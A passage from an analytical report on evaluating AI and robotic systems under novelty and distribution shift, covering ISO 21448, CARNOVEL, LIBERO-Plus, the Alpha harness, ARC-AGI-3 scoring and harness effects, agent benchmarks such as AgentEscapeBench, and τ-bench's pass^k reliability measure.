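Cars and robot arms also have to rely on their first response, because a car can't learn to handle roundabouts through thousands of crashes. Ordinary driving data may contain very few of the situations that matter most for safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for carmakers on this problem, ISO 21448. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or abilities fall short. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty electronics. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 gives examples such as an uncommon road sign that the system can't handle, or an open car door that blocks a sensor's view.

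The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Nothing to fix | Area 2: engineers evaluate the risk and change the system |
| Unknown | Harmless, though nobody has checked | Area 3: engineers search for scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

Engineers try to shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, by collecting or generating many scenarios and running the system through them. When a run reveals hazardous behaviour, that scenario moves to area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. The engineers can then improve the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to the driver, which should make the scenario no longer hazardous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this work as continuing until no unreasonable risk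 remains.

Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, however, so after a suite finds a hundred new hazards, almost none or a great many may remain. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard therefore requires an explicit evaluation of the known scenarios and statistical testing for the unknown ones. For fully automated driving, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds an implicit requirement that generated scenarios cover the real world. This is hard to achieve because a generator varies only what its designers thought to vary.

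"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which is different from being out of distribution for the model. The two will often overlap, and *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe area. But engineers can know about roundabouts and still train a model on data that has none.

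### CARNOVEL: asking several models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained driving systems in the CARLA simulator on recordings of its built-in autopilot in one simulated town. They then tested the systems on CARNOVEL, their benchmark of roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right angles, none of which appeared in the training data. Two earlier systems had scored almost 100% on the CARLA Challenge, which lets agents train on the scenarios it tests. At CARNOVEL's roundabouts, these two systems reached the destination without an infraction in 8% and 20% of trials.

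To notice unfamiliar scenes, Filos and colleagues trained several copies of a model on different random samples of the recordings. Given an observation $x$, copy $k$ scores a planned path $y$ by how likely the expert would be to drive it, written $q_k(y \mid x)$. The warning signal is the disagreement between the copies:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

On familiar roads the copies have learned much the same thing and their scores are close together. In an unfamiliar scene the recordings don't settle the matter, so the scores spread out. The system can also use the disagreement to choose a path, by taking the one whose worst score is highest:

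$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose three copies give path A scores of −1, −1 and −6, and all three give path B −3. Path A has the better average (−2.67 against −3), but its variance is 5.6 and B's is zero. The worst-case rule picks B. The method can't help when every copy makes the same mistake, because it relies on the copies disagreeing.

The worst-case rule succeeded in 42% of roundabout trials, compared with 20% for a single model of the same kind, and in 87.5% of hill trials, compared with 70%. It still failed in more than half of the roundabout trials, so a car using it would be far from usable.

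CARNOVEL adds three measures to the success rate. One of them, the detection score, is the correlation between the model's uncertainty and its infractions over four-second windows. Unlike SAIL-ON's detection accuracy, it gives no credit for noticing a harmless novelty. The researchers also collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. The variance between copies of the model was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood wasn't.

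The recovery score is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in the novel scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. A small positive score is weak evidence that a method detected novelty. If a baseline fails some scenes by chance, another method that is equally unable to detect novelty will pass a few of them, so Filos and colleagues seem too optimistic in saying that such a method should score zero. The score also depends on which baselines the tester picked.

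The adaptation score measures how much the success rate improves as the system receives more demonstrations during the test. When uncertainty, $u(y^*)$, exceeds a threshold, the car requests a path from the expert, follows it and updates its models. This resembles DAgger, except that the car requests help only when it is uncertain. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose with more demonstrations, but the researchers warn that the method needs many of them and can make the models worse at what they learned earlier.

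### LIBERO-Plus: one factor at a time

Robot manipulation had a benchmark problem much like the CARLA Challenge's. Developers of vision-language-action models, the kind of robot model in LIBERO-MOR, usually report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

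In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors separately. They moved the outside camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced background textures, degraded the images, and rearranged or added objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates for four of the ten models in their main comparison.

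| Model | Original | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

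OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. When the outside camera moved, a version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8%, while the version with it scored 59.7%. This would have been hard to predict from their original scores of 95.3% and 97.1%.

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which is debatable for the camera. Some variants doubled its distance from the scene, and others moved it a long way round. Even so, worse views are unlikely to explain the failures. After OpenVLA-OFT was trained further on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes, its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the new views did contain enough information. The same training raised success with altered arm positions only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After this training, moved cameras were no longer an unfamiliar condition for that model.

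### Do the robots replay memorised movements?

Much of the evidence for memorisation comes from tests in which a robot should change its behaviour but doesn't. Zhou and colleagues told a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, the model grabbed the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the model still fetched the salad dressing.

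These are individual demonstrations, but the researchers also measured success rates after moving the target object. OpenVLA's and π0's success rates fell to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the arm moved toward the object's old position. The newer π0.5's success rate did not reach zero until roughly 0.4 units. In LIBERO's Goal tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

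Fei and colleagues similarly found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to keep fetching the soup. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin failed in a similar way. If the scene almost always determines the task during training, a model can get a perfect score without learning what the instruction means.

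An agent that scores high on reworded instructions may understand the new wording, or it may be ignoring the instructions entirely. Testers can tell which by changing the instruction so that the correct action also changes.

The models seem to use vision to steer a familiar movement, but not to check that the movement still suits the scene. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, though this isn't conclusive because solid black frames are themselves very strange inputs. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

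The claim that these models ignore language also needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its clean success rate when they paraphrased the instruction, made it vague or added typing errors. But adding one distracting clause to an otherwise intact instruction left it with 0.5%. A model that ignored the text would not be affected by an extra clause, so something in the text clearly affects the movements, even if it isn't the meaning.

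### Newer robot models

Some models from 2026 do considerably better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all the LIBERO-Plus variants without additional training. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus without additional training in 2025 scored 69.6%, and their specially trained version scored about the same as ABot-M0.

The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) represents movements relative to a local frame derived from its observations, rather than in fixed coordinates. Its success rates are still lowest when the arm's starting pose or the camera is changed, at 66.0% and 69.7%, compared with 98.3% under changed lighting. The 66.0% is more than double the 30.3% that Fei and colleagues got for altered starting poses by adding varied training data. Most of those poses must therefore be workable, so the earlier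 failures can't all be due to impossible tasks.

Other disturbances remain very damaging. π0.5 did best of the seven models in LIBERO-MOR, succeeding on 97.00% of clean runs and 62.68% of perturbed runs. Covering part of the image did the most harm on average, leaving the models with about a third of their clean success rate. Delaying the robot's commands by five steps left them with between 15.7% and 44.5% of their clean rate. Extra objects on the table did much less harm, leaving them with 78% on average.

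Robustness depends on the strength of a disturbance as well as its type. When Chen and colleagues tested three increasing levels of motion blur, π0.5 retained 67.0%, 35.6% and 0.5% of its success rate without disturbance, while another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels. If they had tested only the mildest level, the two models would have seemed about equally robust.

### Alpha: was it the plan or the grip?

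Some robots use a language model for planning and conventional software for movement. If the robot drops a block, the plan may have been bad or the block may have slipped, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) presents a harness that does distinguish between them. It injects faults through middleware, the software between the planner and a simulated arm, so the planner's prompt and the arm's controller stay the same.

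Joy ran each trial twice with the same random seed, block position, friction and fault settings. In one run, the language model Llama 3 wrote the plan. In the other, a scripted planner read the block's exact coordinates and issued a standard sequence of moves. If both runs fail, the fault would probably have defeated any planner of that kind. If only the language model's run fails, the cause is its plan or how the plan reaches the robot.

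| Condition | Trials per planner | Scripted planner succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated observations | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated observations and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

The two planners lost the block in the same nine trials. Without the matched runs, a reader might have blamed the language model for those losses. Excluding the trials with corrupted text, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 trials (55%) and both failed in the other 27.

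The 20-point gap in the totals is not a fair comparison, because the scripted planner passes its moves directly to the controller and never writes any text to corrupt. Joy applied McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different outcomes. If the first planner alone succeeds in $b$ pairs and the second alone in $c$, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(15-0-1)^2}{15} \approx 13.07$$

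which gives $p \approx 0.0003$. All 15 of those pairs come from the fault that only one planner faced. The small $p$-value therefore shows that corrupted text stops a system that needs the text, which nobody doubted. The software check that rejected the text did at least keep the arm still.

The experiment does not support Joy's conclusion that the language model had no reasoning deficit under the physical faults, because the faults were either too easy to handle or impossible to overcome. The outdated observations misplaced the block by 2.5 cm, well within what an 8 cm gripper can tolerate, and every planner failed when the targets shifted. After a slip, neither planner had a routine for picking the block up again. A better planner therefore had almost no chance to score higher, so the identical scores are little evidence of how the two would compare if they could look again and replan.

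Alpha also shows why testers should record the fault that actually occurred. Joy requested observation delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but the simulation had only half a second of history when the planner took its observation, so all three settings produced the same delay. At the lowest setting, the corruption formula gives a probability of about 46%, so all five plans should fail the check only about 2% of the time, yet all five failed. The repeated trials also aren't fully independent. With targets out of reach, all five trials at each setting ended with the same placement error, so they amount to a single trial.

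### Outside the simulator

A simulator lets the tester replay the same slip for two planners, but the results depend partly on the simulator. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that one CARLA update changed the graphics and the pedestrians' behaviour, so scores from older versions were no longer comparable. Moving from the simulator to a street could easily change the scores more than an update does. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Joy tested a physical robot.

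Filos and colleagues also tested their method on recordings of human driving on real roads in Boston and Singapore, measuring the average distance between the predicted path and the one the driver took. The worst-case rule reduced this error in Boston from 3.64 to 3.29. But the researchers couldn't choose how the data was divided, so they couldn't guarantee that the test scenes were out of distribution. The recordings also couldn't show whether the car would recover from a mistake, because a bad prediction never puts a recorded car in the wrong lane.

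Trials on real roads can include reactions and events that no designer listed, and ISO 21448 calls for such trials at several stages. The 2021 draft lists long-term vehicle tests and simulation as ways to validate a system, and also includes monitoring incidents once the system is in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives targets for field tests from the standard, since developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an agreed criterion.

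A simple version of the arithmetic shows why efficiency matters. If harmful events occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. To rule out a rate above $\lambda_0$ with 95% confidence, a fleet must drive

$$d = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda_0} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda_0}$$

without a single event. For a limit of one event per million kilometres, that is 3 million kilometres, and one event along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The result applies only to the roads, weather and software version in the test. A fleet that drove 3 million kilometres in dry weather would have learned very little about snow.

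## Tasks built to be unfamiliar, from ARC in 2019 to the web suites of 2026

Those tests gave cars and robots ordinary jobs in altered surroundings. Testers can also invent new tasks that nobody could have practised. The AI researcher François Chollet argued for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because he considered skill at a known task poor evidence of intelligence. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, he argued, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks while it remains almost unable to generalise.

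Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for how hard the generalisation is. If two programs with the same starting knowledge learn a new card game, one might play well after 20 rounds and the other only after 20,000. They would score the same on a test that let both practise for 20,000 rounds, even though the first learns far more efficiently.

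*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Testers don't need to settle this dispute, because how quickly an agent picks up a new task matters to anyone who plans to give it one.

### ARC's hidden puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is unique, and official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024.

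Hiding the puzzles was not enough to keep them unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer can train a model for them anyway. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, most hidden ones will resemble something in the training data, even if nobody copied them.

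The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while reasoning about a puzzle. ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

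### Games without instructions

The foundation concluded that hidden tasks should differ in kind from the public examples. For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, it built 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tried to write a single program that solved both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If each game needs 200 lines on its own and one 200-line program can solve both, the games are probably too alike.

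Each game is a turn-based puzzle on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click a cell, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player needs only elementary ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. The easy first level teaches the controls, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

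The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, played the game in a harness that let the model write and run code. Astra started with movement and wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to check its predictions against what the game showed.

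Earlier models often settled on a wrong theory of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. It wasted its moves on actions suited to Breakout and scored 0%.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Every game can therefore be solved without training, but the average person would not complete them all.

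### Counting moves

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. On level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline, which is roughly the median count among those who finished the level, and $a_l$ the agent's count. For a game with $n$ levels of which the agent completes the first $k$:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

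$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

$S_l$ is the score for a level and $E$ the score for the game. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and the first term in $E$ stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games. (The paper's own formula has the square outside the cap, which would allow 132% for a level, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

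In a hypothetical five-level game, an agent matches the human action count on level 1, takes 40 actions to the human's 20 on level 2 and 25 to the human's 20 on level 3, and then gets stuck on level 4. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its game score is $(1 + 0.5 + 1.92)/15$, or 22.8%, although it finished 60% of the levels. Random trial and error scores very little. The foundation ends a run when the agent has used five times the human count on a level, and even finishing at that point would score only 4% for the level.

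The score counts only moves in the game. An agent can reason without limit before each move, and the score isn't adjusted for what the agent practised before the test. Chollet's definition requires a tester to control for earlier experience, which nobody outside the developer can measure for a commercial model. Keeping the games secret is a substitute for that control.

### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

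When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, 0.50% in the April revision of the paper. In five-level games, an agent would get that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and finishing no other levels. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's July page on the model. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

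ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
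|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, and with both at high effort, it is 45.1. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out most of the games in either harness but often lost track of its conclusions in the Standard one.

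I don't think it follows that 99.9% measures the harness instead of the model.

The adapter gives the model access to its earlier reasoning but adds no knowledge of the games. Every human participant could also remember their earlier reasoning. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do on such games with its usual software, while the 62.7% score is fairer for comparing it with models that ARC Prize tested in the Standard harness.

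Memory alone doesn't solve the games either. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the threefold gain to retained reasoning and compaction. The same gain would raise Sol's score to about 23%, so most of the difference between 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% would still come from the model. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared the two scores directly, which credits the model with the harness's share of the gain.

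When a harness is written for particular games, the score partly reflects the skill of whoever wrote it. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35. Neither game is among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* lists, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game but not to the other. The paper instead treats the result as evidence that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

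Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its software, while ARC Prize reports 30.16%. The two scores probably come from different games. *Schema* (2026) explains that outside researchers can generally use only the 25 public games, and *VISTA* (2026), a harness paper from October, also relies on them. ARC Prize never reports public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and it distributes a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human solutions. It also reports that one competition entrant found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to results on the hidden ones.

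With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but it now finds that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The Astra run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while human participants received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Unfamiliar software, or hard pictures?

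A low score on an unfamiliar task may have little to do with its unfamiliarity. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, copying their logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, completed every level of all five. The public games are easier and the copies weren't exact, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the model could discover unstated rules when the games were presented as text instead of a grid.

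*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which tests agents on professional software that other benchmarks rarely cover. It has 20 tasks in each of five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks require an agent to follow changes over time, understand graphics or reason about three-dimensional shapes. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no expertise completed over 80%.

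The human result shows that a newcomer can learn the software well enough to do the tasks, but not why the agents failed. The applications are both rare and visually demanding, and either could explain the failures. To separate the causes, a tester would need equally visual tasks in common software, and tasks in the rare software that an agent could do through text. If agents scored 20% on the first set and 70% on the second, the main problem would be vision, whereas the reverse would indicate unfamiliarity.

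Other benchmarks suggest that vision is a large part of the explanation. In *GameDevBench* (2026), agents working on video games had a success rate of 46.9% on gameplay tasks but 31.6% on 2D graphics tasks. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 visual feedback raised its overall success rate from 33.3% to 47.7%. *GoldiBench* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It gives agents the right editing tools and has them judge how much of each to apply by comparing a starting image with a target image. Open models could imperfectly turn a measured difference between the images into tool settings, but they failed to read that difference from the images.

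*GoldiBench* also found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 almost never revised their work, a failing distinct from weak vision and unfamiliarity. Agents could render their result up to four times and correct it, but these two stopped after the first render in 99.8% and 100% of these episodes, respectively, even though the results were often visibly off target. Rarity may matter less than the GauntletBench result suggests, since agents also do badly across a broader range of software. The best agent completed 37.0% of the 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro*, which cover 20 web applications and sometimes involve audio and video.

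### Escape rooms made of tools

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses text-only escape-room puzzles in which the agent calls real software tools to find a final answer. Each puzzle is structured as a dependency graph, a loop-free diagram with arrows from each tool or item to the tools that need its output.

A program builds the graph backwards from the last tool. If that tool decrypts a message and needs a key, the program looks for a part that can supply one, either already in the puzzle or new, such as a tool that computes a hash from a text. The new tool needs a text, so the program looks for a source of text, and continues until the puzzle has the planned number of parts. It discards any graph with the same structure as an earlier one. A language model then chooses the starting values and writes the clues, and the program runs the tools forward to compute the answer.

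The agent starts with a description of the room and can inspect an object or call a tool. Some successful calls reveal more tools and items, and after a failed call the agent learns which inputs were wrong. There are 60 puzzles at each difficulty from 5 to 20 parts and 30 puzzles with 25 parts. The table shows the percentage solved.

| | 5 parts | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
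| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 31.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 86.7 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 78.3 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 36.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 88.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 86.7 | 63.3 | 31.7 | 15.0 | – |
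| GPT-5 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 11.7 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.3 | 58.3 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.7 | 35.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0 | 11.7 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

Guo and colleagues conclude that model performance drops sharply when tasks depart from familiar templates. The table doesn't support this very well, because the short puzzles are just as unfamiliar as the long ones and four models solved at least 90% of them. The individual tools, such as Base64 decoding and ZIP extraction, are also standard software covered in any large model's training data. The columns differ in the number of dependent steps. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester would need to compare the puzzles with ordinary workflows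 that have the same number of dependent steps.

The constant-error formula from the start of the report assumes that each part goes wrong at a fixed rate, so the success rate on 25 parts should equal the rate on 5 parts raised to the fifth power. For Opus 4.6, this predicts $0.90^5$, or 59%, and the observed rate was 60.0%. The prediction is about 85% for GPT-5.4, which scored 43.3%, and about 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 13.3%. Opus 4.6's decline is therefore about what length alone would cause, while the other two models made more errors per part as the puzzles grew. These comparisons are rough because there were only 30 puzzles at the hardest level.

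The run records show that agents called tools too early and gave them the wrong inputs. On 20-part puzzles, 17.1% of Opus 4.6's calls to dependent tools came before it had solved everything those tools depended on, compared with 45.1% for Doubao. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at taking inputs from the correct earlier results, but it did so in only 52.6% of such calls. Many agents still solved a good share of the parts. MiniMax-M2 finished 5.0% of the 20-part puzzles but solved 43% of their parts on average.

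### How a task stops being new

To keep tasks unfamiliar, ARC-AGI-3 relies mainly on secrecy, AgentEscapeBench on generation and GauntletBench on rare domains. Secrecy protects the private games themselves, but once the public games were out, any developer could produce thousands of similar ones and train on them. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may thus reflect better general learning, practice on similar games or both. Practice is less useful because the private games differ from the public ones, but it may still have contributed.

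Each official test of a commercial model also makes the semi-private games less secret, because it sends them to the provider's servers. The foundation acknowledges that this creates a small risk of leaks. Because the games are hidden, outsiders can't examine them for flaws or repeat the results.

Designers who generate puzzles automatically don't need to keep them secret, since they can make new ones after every test. Memorised answers are useless, but a developer can use the same generator to make training data. AgentEscapeBench uses 32 basic tool templates, and an agent trained on thousands of its puzzles would find a new one about as familiar as a CoinRun agent finds a new level. Adding new kinds of parts helps more than adding new seeds. *GPTNT* (Parekh and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial bomb-defusal game whose players keep writing modifications, so the benchmark can gain mechanics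 that its designers never planned.

Rare domains stay unfamiliar to agents only while developers have little reason to train on them. A benchmark that exposes a weakness in circuit design gives developers a reason, and its automatic scoring can supply the reward signal for training. The trained agent may be more useful to engineers who want help with circuits, but its score will no longer show how it copes with software it hasn't trained on.

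Such training no longer takes much human effort. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a model first attempts each of 24 tasks from public benchmarks six times. An agent then studies the model's failures and successes on a task and writes a new training task that targets what the model needs to improve. Training on these new tasks can make a benchmark less novel to the model even if none of its questions are copied.

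Some agents already train on ARC-AGI-3. *The Trinity* (October 2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists it among 28 training benchmarks and DiG-bench among 18 reserved for testing.

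## Reworded requests, random faults and changing environments, 2024 to early 2026

An agent can also fail at a routine task, even one that it completed in its previous run. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents repeatedly on the same requests. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. Only one final state of the database satisfies both the customer and the policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in that state and whether the agent has told the customer any required facts, such as the refund amount.

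The simulated customer wants the same thing in every run but words it differently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed. If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits programmers who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes their tests, but a customer's request normally gets only one attempt.

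GPT-4o, the best of twelve models, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k, because some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on every task and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives $0.612^8$, or 2%, which is far too low. When the researchers ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, its success rates varied widely from task to task.

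Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Its average and its pass^8 are then both 90%. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 between 43% and 90%. A company could give its staff the tasks this agent always fails, but it can't predict which runs of an agent with random lapses will fail. Readers can tell these cases apart if testers publish a success rate for each task.

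Repeating a task doesn't show whether the agent is following the rules it was given. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by only 4.4 points on retail tasks, but by 22.4 points on airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive. GPT-4o seems to have relied mostly on common sense in the retail tasks, so it might well miss a change to a rule there.

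Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), for example, reports it for τ-bench and for τ-trait, an extension with more varied customer personalities and new domains such as telehealth.

### ReliabilityBench: rewording and faults together

ReliabilityBench, from Gupta, combines pass^k with two other kinds of variation, in the wording of the request and in the reliability of the tools. It calls the result a reliability surface:

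$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\text{pass}^k(\text{perturb}_\varepsilon(\tau)) \mid \text{faults at level } \lambda\right]$$

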